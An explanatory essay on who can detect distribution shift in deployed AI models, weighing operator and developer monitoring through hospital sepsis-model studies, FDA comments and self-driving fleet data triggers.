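# Who can detect distribution shift in a deployed AI system: the developer or the operator

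## Distribution shift and what each party knows

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer used to train or test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. People usually call it drift when the difference builds up over time. Distribution shift matters because a model learns patterns from past cases, and those patterns may not hold for new ones. A model fitted to one hospital's patients in 2018 may not fit patients in another town, or in the same hospital eight years later.

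Both the developer, which builds and supplies the model, and the operator, such as a hospital or bank that uses it, are in a position to notice distribution shift. The developer knows what went into building the model, while the operator sees its current inputs and often learns how the cases turned out. Some people conclude that the operator should watch for shift, others that the developer should, and others that both should, with an independent body between them. The methods for detecting shift are also unsettled. The FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices in the US, has asked the public how best to detect changes in the performance of AI devices after their release.

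### One model in forty hospitals

In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells one risk model to 40 hospitals. The model uses a patient's age, symptoms and test results to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain disease. The vendor does not change the model after the first sale. Each hospital runs it on 5,000 cases a year, and 250 of those patients (5%) have the disease. Across all 40 hospitals, that makes 10,000 sick patients among 200,000 cases a year.

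The hospitals flag every patient whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that in the vendor's tests the model flagged 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A hospital where those rates hold gets 200 correct flags and 475 false ones a year, and the model misses 50 sick patients.

### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the inputs to the model and Y for the outcome, meaning what turns out to be true of the patient. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

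P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with a given outcome. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for measuring shift and defines each standard kind of shift as a change in one factor while the factor paired with it stays the same.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. Say one of the 40 hospitals takes over a group of rural practices, and its patients become older. An 80-year-old with a given set of test results is as likely to have the disease as before, but there are more 80-year-olds. Accuracy can still fall. Suppose the model misses 15% of sick patients under 75 and 40% of those 75 or older, and the older group grows from 20% of the sick to 60%. The overall miss rate rises from 20% to 30%. With 250 sick patients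 a year, the model misses 75 instead of 50, although its miss rate within each age group is unchanged.

In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Suppose an outbreak doubles the share of patients with the disease to 10%, but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. The model still flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, which over a year means 400 correct flags and 450 false ones. The share of flags that are correct rises from 30% to 47%, but the model's probabilities are now too low. By Bayes' rule, each patient's odds of disease rise by the same factor as the overall odds, which went from 5:95 to 10:90, a factor of about 2.1. A patient whom the model scores at 20% now has a risk of about 35%. Label shift therefore almost always changes P(Y|X) too, so the kinds of shift are less separate than their names suggest.

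In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now predicts different outcomes, though in the textbook case P(X) stays the same. The best-known hospital example comes from a 2021 letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier, to raise alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, false alerts increased sharply, and the hospital's AI committee switched the model off.

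Michigan's case combined concept shift with a change in the mix of patients. Pure cases seem to be rare. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) consider mixtures more common than not in healthcare, and *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures the same. The latter adds that one kind of shift can have several origins. A change in P(X), for example, may come from different patients or from a different way of measuring them. Butler, Riley and colleagues also add a fourth kind of shift, in which P(Y) holds steady and P(X|Y) changes, as when new imaging equipment shows the same disease differently.

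Shift also occurs between places. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes "setting drift", caused by moving a model to a new site, from "temporal drift". Setting drift can be large. In a supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues cite a rheumatoid arthritis model whose AUC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The vendor with 40 customers may therefore face 40 different shifts on the first day, before anything at any hospital has changed.

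### Faults in the data pipeline

Sometimes the patients and the disease stay the same and only the record changes. Suppose a laboratory switches its glucose reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, so a healthy value of 90 becomes 5. A model built on the old unit still processes the 5 as milligrams per decilitre, a level that no living patient would have. On a monitoring chart the change looks like an enormous covariate shift, but P(Y|X) has changed too, because a recorded 5 now means a healthy patient.

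Changes in how data is coded cause subtler problems. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, which found that one in six diagnostic categories changed in frequency by more than 20% as soon as the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. They also describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly lost accuracy when new data-management software began to record identical measurements slightly differently. Changing the form of the inputs solved the problem.

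Li and Plebani (2026) point out in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* that a model may fail to transfer even when the test name and unit match, because a laboratory result also depends on the instrument, its calibration and the batch of reagent.

The repair depends on this distinction. A hospital with older patients may need a new threshold or a retrained model, whereas a hospital whose data use the wrong unit needs someone to correct the conversion. Retraining on the faulty data would hide the error until somebody fixed the unit, and that fix would cause a second shift.

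### How a fixed model loses accuracy

A model's accuracy also depends on the data it receives. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write performance as M = g(f, p), where f is the model, p is the distribution of the data and g is a measure such as the share of correct answers. Performance can therefore fall when p changes, even though the vendor has frozen f.

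*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares how a sepsis model built on intensive-care data from 2008–2010 performed in that period and in 2017–2019. With an alert at 10% risk and 11 sepsis cases in every 100 patients, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients in the later period. The system does not crash when this happens. Fernández-Narro and colleagues describe "silent failures", in which the system keeps producing predictions without a warning.

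Using a model can shift the data. Dolin and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts readmission to hospital. Staff give flagged patients extra care, which prevents some readmissions, and those flags then look like mistakes in the records. The model's apparent accuracy may therefore fall when a hospital acts on its predictions well.

### Three separate questions

Dolin and colleagues distinguish two statistical tests. One checks whether the old and new data come from the same distribution, and the other checks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance τ, which someone has to choose on clinical grounds. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, a paper on a monitoring method, add a third task, finding the root cause.

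Some distribution shifts are harmless. In an example from Prinster and colleagues, a sepsis model begins to receive data from more young adults, a group that is well covered in the training data and whose risk is easier to predict. A test of the inputs alone would detect this change, even though no alarm is needed. An alarm would be warranted if many patients were much older than any in the training data.

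Nor is it easy to guess in advance which changes do harm. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model for predicting death in hospital on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals had moved to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. That is one of the standard examples of a cause of shift, and Finlayson and colleagues list it, but the Toronto team detected no shift from it. At another hospital the number of two other blood tests changed. This sounds like a triviality, and it did shift the data. Among patients with respiratory disease the model's AUC fell by 0.12. (The troponin result needs some care, since failing to detect a shift is weaker than showing that there was none.)

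The closest real case to the 40-hospital example leaves two of the three questions open. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from Epic's sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients triggering an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Something had plainly changed, but the study did not measure the model's accuracy. The hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average, so even a perfectly accurate model might have raised more alerts.

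A British trial of Google's system for reading mammograms got further, with the developer and the hospitals working together. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the system silently at two screening services in 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016. It marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older data, so the system still ranked women as well as before, but the threshold no longer fitted. Newer scanners are one possible cause, because in the older data the recall rate within one manufacturer's machines was 10.9% on a newer scanner and 6.3% on its predecessor. However, the women attending also varied a good deal from week to week, and the human readers' results changed too.

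Misdiagnosing the cause of a shift leads to an ineffective repair. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and reweight the data to compensate, which barely helps. The measurements need calibration instead, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, a fact that the input distributions alone do not reveal.

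### Who holds the evidence

Detecting a change in the data requires the live inputs and a reference sample from the training data, the test data or an early period of use. To detect a fall in performance, someone needs outcomes and an earlier performance figure. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test at one academic centre in which Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. That result is poor, but it does not show a fall without an earlier figure to compare it with. Finding the cause of a change requires knowledge of the model, its failure modes and local events such as the arrival of a new scanner.

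Developers know the training data by default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that makers of general-purpose models know what data they trained on, which safety problems arose in development and how the models did in internal tests, and that much of this stays undisclosed. Buyers of medical models may get a little more. Finlayson and colleagues say that a publication or information sheet typically gives the demographics of the patients whose data were used to develop a model. A hospital can use such a sheet to see that its own patients are older, but not to compare full joint distributions.

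The operator has the local knowledge, though rarely in one place. The checklist in the same letter assigns a hospital's AI committee to track new devices and software, and relies on bedside clinicians to report subtle changes in practice. The vendor learns of neither unless someone tells it. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* shows how much there is to know. It covered 498 machines in the UK and found a range of software versions, processing settings and dose levels. The audit drew on information embedded in the image files, so a developer that received the live images could also detect some of these differences. The audit did not test how the differences affect AI performance.

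The operator also holds most of the outcome data, which is often late, expensive to collect or missing. In Kelly and colleagues' older data, 2,001 women had cancer, and the original screening found 876 of them. The other 1,125 cases were found between screenings or at the next visit three years later. A clinic that judged the system by what it knew within a few months would have counted many missed cancers as correct all-clears.

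The table gives the usual division between a vendor and its customers, and what becomes of it under other arrangements.

| What monitoring needs | Vendor and separate operator | Developer runs its own product | Operator built its own model | Integrator between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sample | Developer; the operator can collect one from early use | Developer | Operator | Developer; the integrator may have its own test data |
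| Live inputs | Operator; also the developer if the model runs on its servers or the contract provides for sharing | Developer | Operator | Operator, and often the integrator |
| Outcomes | Operator, late and with gaps | Developer, if the product records them | Operator, late and with gaps | Operator |
| Knowledge of the model and its failure modes | Developer | Developer | Operator | Developer; the integrator knows the settings it chose |
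| Knowledge of local events | Operator, spread over departments | Developer for its own systems, less so for its users' circumstances | Operator, spread over departments | Operator for wards and devices, integrator for connections and codes |

A company that both develops and operates a system can have nearly all the information needed to detect distribution shift. A navigation app that predicts arrival times, for instance, can record the actual time when the trip ends. A bank that built its own credit model has to decide which department should monitor it, and still waits months or years to learn which borrowers default.

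The integrator, which may be a separate firm, complicates detection most. It connects the vendor's model to a hospital's record system and translates local codes and units into the inputs the model requires. If an update to its software introduces an error in the glucose conversion, the laboratory's records remain correct and the vendor's model is unchanged, so neither the hospital nor the vendor would find the fault by checking its own part.

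## The case for monitoring by the operator

Supporters of monitoring by the operator hold that a model's accuracy is always its accuracy at a particular hospital, with that hospital's patients, equipment and practices, so the hospital is the place to measure it. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues gave this view its slogan in *All models are local* (2023) and argued for it later that year in a letter to *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*.

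### Recurring local validation

In the letter, Youssef and colleagues attack the usual reliance on external validation, which means testing a model on data from hospitals that took no part in its development. Many people treat a pass on one or a few such datasets as proof that the model works, but they object that researchers often choose the datasets because they are available, whether or not they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also use inputs that reflect both the patient's biology and how a hospital delivers care. If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible. The benefit to patients varies even more than the accuracy, since it depends on what staff do with a score. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) base a similar view on differences between places and periods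 in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

The proposed replacement is recurring local validation. A hospital first runs the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", scoring current patients without showing staff the scores, and compares the scores with the patients' outcomes. Data from this phase can be used to fine-tune the model, adjusting its parameters to local patients. After launch, the hospital repeats the comparison at intervals. Youssef and colleagues say that even a small amount of data from a short period can help, but they do not say how often to repeat the check or how large a drop in performance should prompt action.

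This argument establishes where the measurement has to happen, but not who should do it, because a vendor with access to the hospital's records could run the same comparison. The case for the operator therefore also depends on what a hospital can see and do that a vendor usually cannot.

### What the operator can see and do

Hospital staff see new cases first. When COVID-19 disrupted Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan, nurses were the first to warn of too many alerts. According to the 24-hospital study by Wong and colleagues, Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Across all 24 hospitals, alerts had already risen a week after the first case, when 11% of patients had one, and the share reached 15% the following week. A weekly count of alerts, which requires no outcome data, might have prompted staff to investigate before the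 nurses' complaints led to a pause. Alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied at the smaller ones, so an average across all the hospitals would have misrepresented some of them.

A hospital is also more likely to know why its data have changed. The second version of Epic's model gives unreliable scores in the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, and Epic advises ignoring them. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) found that 10% of sepsis patients at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta met the criteria for sepsis in that window, and so had no usable score beforehand, compared with 30% at Michigan. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood. If a laboratory lost its night shift, more patients would probably lack a usable score in that first hour, and the laboratory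 manager could explain why the same day.

Working out which patients really had sepsis requires access to their records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They checked their automated definitions of sepsis by reading 35 randomly chosen patient records. An outside firm would need the hospital's permission to read those records.

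Finally, the operator can stop using the model at once. Marcus Schabacker made this the centre of his advice to buyers in November 2026. He heads ECRI, a nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices and has an FDA contract to help evaluate AI devices in use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he urged hospitals to decide before they buy a device how they will detect its failures and who can take it offline. The article divides that authority into three decisions: to override the device for one patient, to suspend it across a unit, and to bring it back into use. Schabacker also doubted that a nominal human check offers much protection. A hospital may require a clinician to look at every X-ray that an AI system has read, but it cannot learn from brief glances how often clinicians catch the system's serious errors.

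However, switching a model off can disrupt work that depends on it. The four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues could not test both versions of the sepsis model silently, because they depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that relies on a model in this way needs a fallback before it can switch the model off.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance based on much of this argument. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* calls local monitoring "critical" because outside firms build many of the tools, which may not be reviewed consistently at the hospital. It advises hospitals to ask, before buying a tool, how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles their own patients. Afterwards, hospitals should regularly test the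 tool's performance, compare its outputs with known values, and report persistent errors to their leadership and the vendor. Tools that influence clinical decisions need more frequent checks than tools that help with paperwork. The guidance is voluntary and names no statistical test, sample size or tolerance. It also allows the vendor to do some of the monitoring, since it tells hospitals to discuss responsibility for monitoring when they negotiate the contract.

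### The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model

The best-known evidence for local checking is a 2021 study in which University of Michigan researchers tested the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's patients. Hundreds of hospitals already had the model. The researchers described their work as the model's first independent validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

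They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and checked the model's scores against a definition of sepsis based on criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model had the AUC of 0.63 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation.

At the threshold Michigan used, the model raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to examine eight people to find one case. The model caught only about 840 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and clinicians gave antibiotics in time to all but 183 of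 those patients. These 183, 7% of everyone with sepsis, are roughly the group whose treatment an alert could have changed.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning that should come before real use. It said the low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to flag more patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would want a higher one. Epic counted the 183 patients in the model's favour because staff might otherwise have missed them. It also rejected the charge of secrecy, telling Fierce Healthcare that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and all the inputs.

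The threshold does not explain the low AUC, because AUC summarises performance over every threshold. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The setting was not very hypothetical either. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Michigan's operations committee chose an alert threshold of six, within the range of five to eight that Epic suggested. Epic, the developer, was more convincing when it said that each health system has to set its own thresholds, which is close to what Youssef and colleagues argue.

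### Shift, a different definition or a poor model

The gap between the 0.63 in the Michigan result and Epic's figures has several causes. Distribution shift may well be one, since Epic built the model on data from three other health organisations, but later studies suggest that some of the others were large. People often cite the Michigan result as a case of distribution shift, and *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems*, a review of AI in healthcare, treats "dataset shift between development and deployment populations" as the result's technical lesson.

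One cause is the definition of sepsis. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh said the model had, in effect, learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

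Kamran and colleagues showed how much the timing matters by varying only which of the model's scores they counted across 77,582 stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It was 0.62, almost the 2021 figure, when they counted only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also dropped the scores that came after staff had ordered treatment or tests for sepsis. The reason is probably "label leakage", which means the model's inputs include signs that a clinician already suspects sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. This flaw would exist even if Michigan's patients exactly matched the training data, and comparing the two sets of inputs would not reveal it.

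Even with a better model, measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits and scored it against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 with the definition most common in research, and 0.94 with one based on Medicare's quality rules. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Whether predictions are scored by patient or individually can make an even larger difference. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC at Tufts Medical Center of 0.86 using each patient's highest score and 0.62 judging every prediction separately. An operator that wants to detect shift therefore has to keep its definition, time limit and unit of counting the same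 from one check to the next, or a change of method will look like a change in the patients.

The first version was also a weaker model than the second, which Epic released in 2022 after announcing that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients. A 2026 study by Wong and colleagues compared both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. All four systems had tuned the second version on their own records, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from tuning and how much from a better design.

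The same study is better evidence than the 2021 one that performance depends on the site. It used the same definition and method at all four health systems, and the first version's performance still ranged from poor to good. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold.

Part of this variation may arise because sepsis is harder to predict in some patients than in others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model's first version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in such patients, so a model trained on the hospital's own records could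 also struggle. The second version did worse at the two university referral centres than at the other two systems, although each had tuned it locally.

None of these studies shows the model getting worse over time at one hospital. Dutta and colleagues looked for such a decline week by week over nearly six months and found no drift. The clearest sign of change over time in Epic's model remains the COVID-19 episode, which nurses noticed without a validation study.

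### Hospitals without a research department

One objection is that Michigan is a research hospital, with people who could extract tens of thousands of records, build a definition of sepsis from them and analyse the results. Fierce Healthcare quotes an editorial published with the 2021 study as saying that health systems "must support data scientists" for this kind of work. The editorial also warned that more complex models might make local validation impossible in practice, which would put more of the responsibility on developers. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a nonprofit, says that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Youssef and his co-authors work at Stanford, Duke and Oxford, which may be relevant.

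Supporters reply that a hospital can scale the work to its means. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to use their existing quality and patient-safety teams where possible, to concentrate on the tools closest to clinical decisions, and to get help from contractors or vendor-supplied monitoring dashboards. IHI suggests academic partners or consultants. Some hospitals outside the richest centres have also taken part in this kind of work. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model's first version in two county emergency departments in Houston, and MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, took part in the 2026 study. However, the Houston team included members of the county system's own data science department and of two medical schools.

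A small hospital can do the simpler monitoring tasks itself, such as counting alerts, collecting complaints from nurses and deciding who may switch a model off. Measuring accuracy is harder, and if the hospital relies on the vendor's dashboard for it, the developer is doing that part of the monitoring.

Even skilled staff are limited by how few cases one hospital sees. Each of the 40 hospitals in the earlier example has 250 sick patients a year, or about 21 a month. If the model's true detection rate is 80%, chance alone will put most monthly rates between about 60% and 95%. A fall to 70% would therefore be hard to see in one month's data, though it would usually show in a full year's.

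Little research has tested whether ordinary hospitals can make this work. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for *Clinical AI Beyond Development* and found only 18 studies or reports that met their criteria for evidence on clinical AI after its development. Few involved direct monitoring of a system in use, and those came mainly from high-income settings and from radiology. The reviewers found that hospitals could act on monitoring more easily when they had already decided how to respond to a bad result, which fits Schabacker's advice to settle who has authority before buying.

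## The case for monitoring by the developer

Many hospitals do not want to do this monitoring, and their representatives have told the FDA so. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked what data people use to monitor AI devices in clinical settings, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they respond when performance falls. It received more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reports that hospitals and medical groups wanted monitoring after release but considered it the manufacturers' job, while manufacturers asked the FDA to rely on existing rules.

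### What the hospitals argue

The American Hospital Association (2025), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, wrote that vendors must answer for "the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It said that hospitals assess the models they use, but that many models are "black boxes", so hospital staff have more difficulty finding their flaws. Rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients may also lack the staff and money to keep measuring how the models perform, and many of these hospitals have not adopted AI tools.

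The association wants the FDA to set standards for vendors, including performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation, and rules on what vendors must tell users. The manufacturer's duty might range from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's risk class. The association also suggested adding a field to the FDA's reports of device problems, which currently have categories only for malfunction, injury and death. The new field would record a gap between the training data and the patients a device serves. The association does not discuss the difficulty that a manufacturer has the training data but not the data on those patients.

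The American College of Surgeons took a similar position, according to MedTech Dive. It supported monitoring after release but wanted vendors, not surgeons or other clinicians, to do it. In an earlier letter to Congress, the American College of Surgeons (2024) had called clinical experts the best people to monitor whether a tool stays clinically valid. The two positions are compatible if vendors do the routine measurement and clinicians judge what the results mean for patients.

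Opacity is a weaker argument for monitoring by the developer than it seems. The Michigan researchers measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model from its scores and the patients' records, without needing its formula. Opacity becomes a problem later, when someone has to explain or correct a fall in accuracy. The staffing argument is stronger, but it shows only that small hospitals need help, which someone other than the vendor could provide.

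Hospitals also have money at stake, because whoever monitors a model pays for the work and may be blamed for what it misses. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026), which represents more than 1,000 for-profit hospitals and health systems, told the US health department that developers must be accountable when a flaw in their tool causes harm. It also listed as unresolved who is accountable when a vendor builds a tool and a hospital configures and monitors it.

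The same dispute has since spread to generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, which drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups again wanted the makers to be responsible, this time arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

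### What the developer knows and can do

The developer's knowledge of the training data is a better argument for developer monitoring than hospitals' weaknesses in monitoring. Suppose a vendor trained a model used in 40 hospitals on 90,000 patients, of whom only 400 were over 90. If one hospital begins to treat many more patients over 90, the vendor can tell that the model's estimates for them rest on very few examples. The hospital sees the same patients but has no reason to worry about the estimates, because it doesn't know what the training data contained. Public FDA summaries of cleared devices often omit even the size of the training set.

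Operators know that they lack detailed results from vendors' validation studies. The College of American Pathologists (2025) said vendors should provide detailed case tables from these studies, showing how the model and human experts did on the same cases, so that laboratories can compare those results with their own.

A developer may also know of particular weaknesses in its model and can watch for changes that would make them matter. Epic knew that its second sepsis model depends on an early blood count, so it could watch for a rise in the share of patients whose counts arrive late. A general test for shift would have to cover every input, including many that hardly affect the score.

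However, developers may not know much about how their models perform for subgroups. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial. Most of the studies were observational, with small, homogeneous patient groups and limited subgroup analyses. Developers may hold unpublished results, but a company that never tested its model on people over 90 has no special knowledge of how well it works for them.

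The vendor's other advantage is that it has many customers. Suppose six of the 40 hospitals install the same update to their laboratory software in different months, and at each one the share of patients flagged drops the following week. Any one of the six would have a dozen possible explanations, including a quiet week. The vendor would see six drops, each just after the same update, and could warn the other 34 hospitals before they installed it. For this it needs weekly counts of flags and the software versions, but no diagnoses. (Combining hospitals also makes small changes in accuracy easier to detect.)

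Finally, only the developer can usually retrain a commercial model. A hospital can adjust the threshold, correct its own data feed or switch the model off, but it cannot retrain a proprietary model on data from patients in their nineties. This is a good reason for the developer to receive monitoring results, but a weaker reason for it to do the measuring, because a hospital that finds a fall in accuracy can report it.

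A vendor that monitors its own model also chooses the standard for judging it. If Epic alone had monitored its first sepsis model, using its own billing-based definition of sepsis, its reports might have stayed reassuring for years.

### What manufacturers accept and resist

Manufacturers acknowledge that they have duties after a sale. AdvaMed (2026), the largest association of device makers, wrote that manufacturers and the FDA continue to monitor devices in clinical use. In its comments on the FDA's request, it said that existing quality-system rules provide "robust mechanisms" for this. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) agreed. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes MDMA's list of the controls that apply to every device, including monitoring feedback, handling complaints, dealing with products that fail their specifications,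 and making improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints.

AdvaMed, a trade association for medical device manufacturers, resists a separate set of duties for AI. It told the FDA that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could harm both safety and innovation. It later objected to the "blanket recommendations" for more oversight after release in the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, and said it preferred consensus standards to a new system of third-party evaluation. It is more supportive of a procedure that lets a manufacturer make later changes to a device under a plan the FDA has authorised in advance. That would make repairs quicker, but someone would still have to detect that the model needs repair.

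Both associations also wanted the draft guidance to cover only deep learning, according to *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* (Eglovitch, 2025). They argued that older FDA guidance on software is better suited to simpler models, such as linear regression and decision trees. But distribution shift can affect simpler models too. COVID-19 disrupted the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which was a form of logistic regression.

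Whether the existing controls are enough depends on how a manufacturer applies them. A manufacturer that mostly waits for complaints will learn of the problems that users notice, such as Michigan's excess of alerts, but it may not learn of missed patients, because they produce no alert to complain about. The hospital whose patients became older might find its 25 extra missed cases only by comparing a year's scores with its diagnoses.

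### Does a fixed model need monitoring?

MDMA went further than AdvaMed. According to MedTech Dive, it said that "locked" models, which do not change on their own after release, may carry lower risk and may not require postmarket monitoring, while models that update themselves from new data might need special measures.

A fixed model can still lose accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the data. The FDA names changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure as causes of drift, and all of these lie outside the model. The American College of Radiology (2025) told the agency that the way people use a device affects its performance "even when the underlying model remains the same". For instance, tired staff on a night shift may override more alerts. The College added that performance also varies with scanner updates and the mix of patients.

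*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) states that models deteriorate on new data over time until they are no longer reliable. That is too strong as a general rule, since the team at Mass General Brigham found no drift in nearly six months of weekly checks on a sepsis model. But a fixed model is more vulnerable to changes in the patients than one that updates itself, because it cannot adapt to them.

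Some supporters of monitoring make a related mistake. The American Hospital Association said that AI tools continually update themselves, and the National Health Council, a patient group, wrote that AI devices "evolve continuously through iterative learning". If self-updating were the main reason to monitor, MDMA's argument about fixed models would have some merit.

MDMA's claim makes more sense if it refers only to special monitoring, since a fixed model would still be subject to the general controls MDMA lists, including complaint handling. If a fixed model's accuracy falls, the cause must lie in the data or in how people use the model, and the test results from before its release still describe the same model. Copies of a self-updating model at 40 hospitals could soon become 40 different models, none tested in its current form.

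Some devices have unusually stable inputs, for example because the manufacturer makes both the sensor and the model, and occasional checks may be enough for them. But the amount of monitoring should depend on how stable the inputs are and how much harm an error could do, and neither can be inferred from the fact that a model is fixed.

### Self-driving fleets

Developers of self-driving cars, for example, can monitor them using live data the cars send back. A car can record its camera images, position, software version and planned path, as well as what happened next. Uploading all of this would be impractical, so engineers write triggers, which are conditions that make the car save and upload a short clip.

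Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in a 2021 talk that his team had used 221 triggers to collect training data. One responded to disagreement between the cameras and the radar, another to a detected vehicle that flickered in and out of view, and others to unusually hard braking by the driver. A trigger can select a clip that nobody has labeled, because each of these events suggests that the model may be wrong.

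With driving software, the recording that a prediction is based on often shows the outcome within seconds. If the software predicts that the car ahead will stay in its lane, the next few seconds of video show whether the car did. The developer can therefore check a huge number of predictions without asking anyone to judge the outcome. In breast screening, by contrast, some outcomes are not known for three years.

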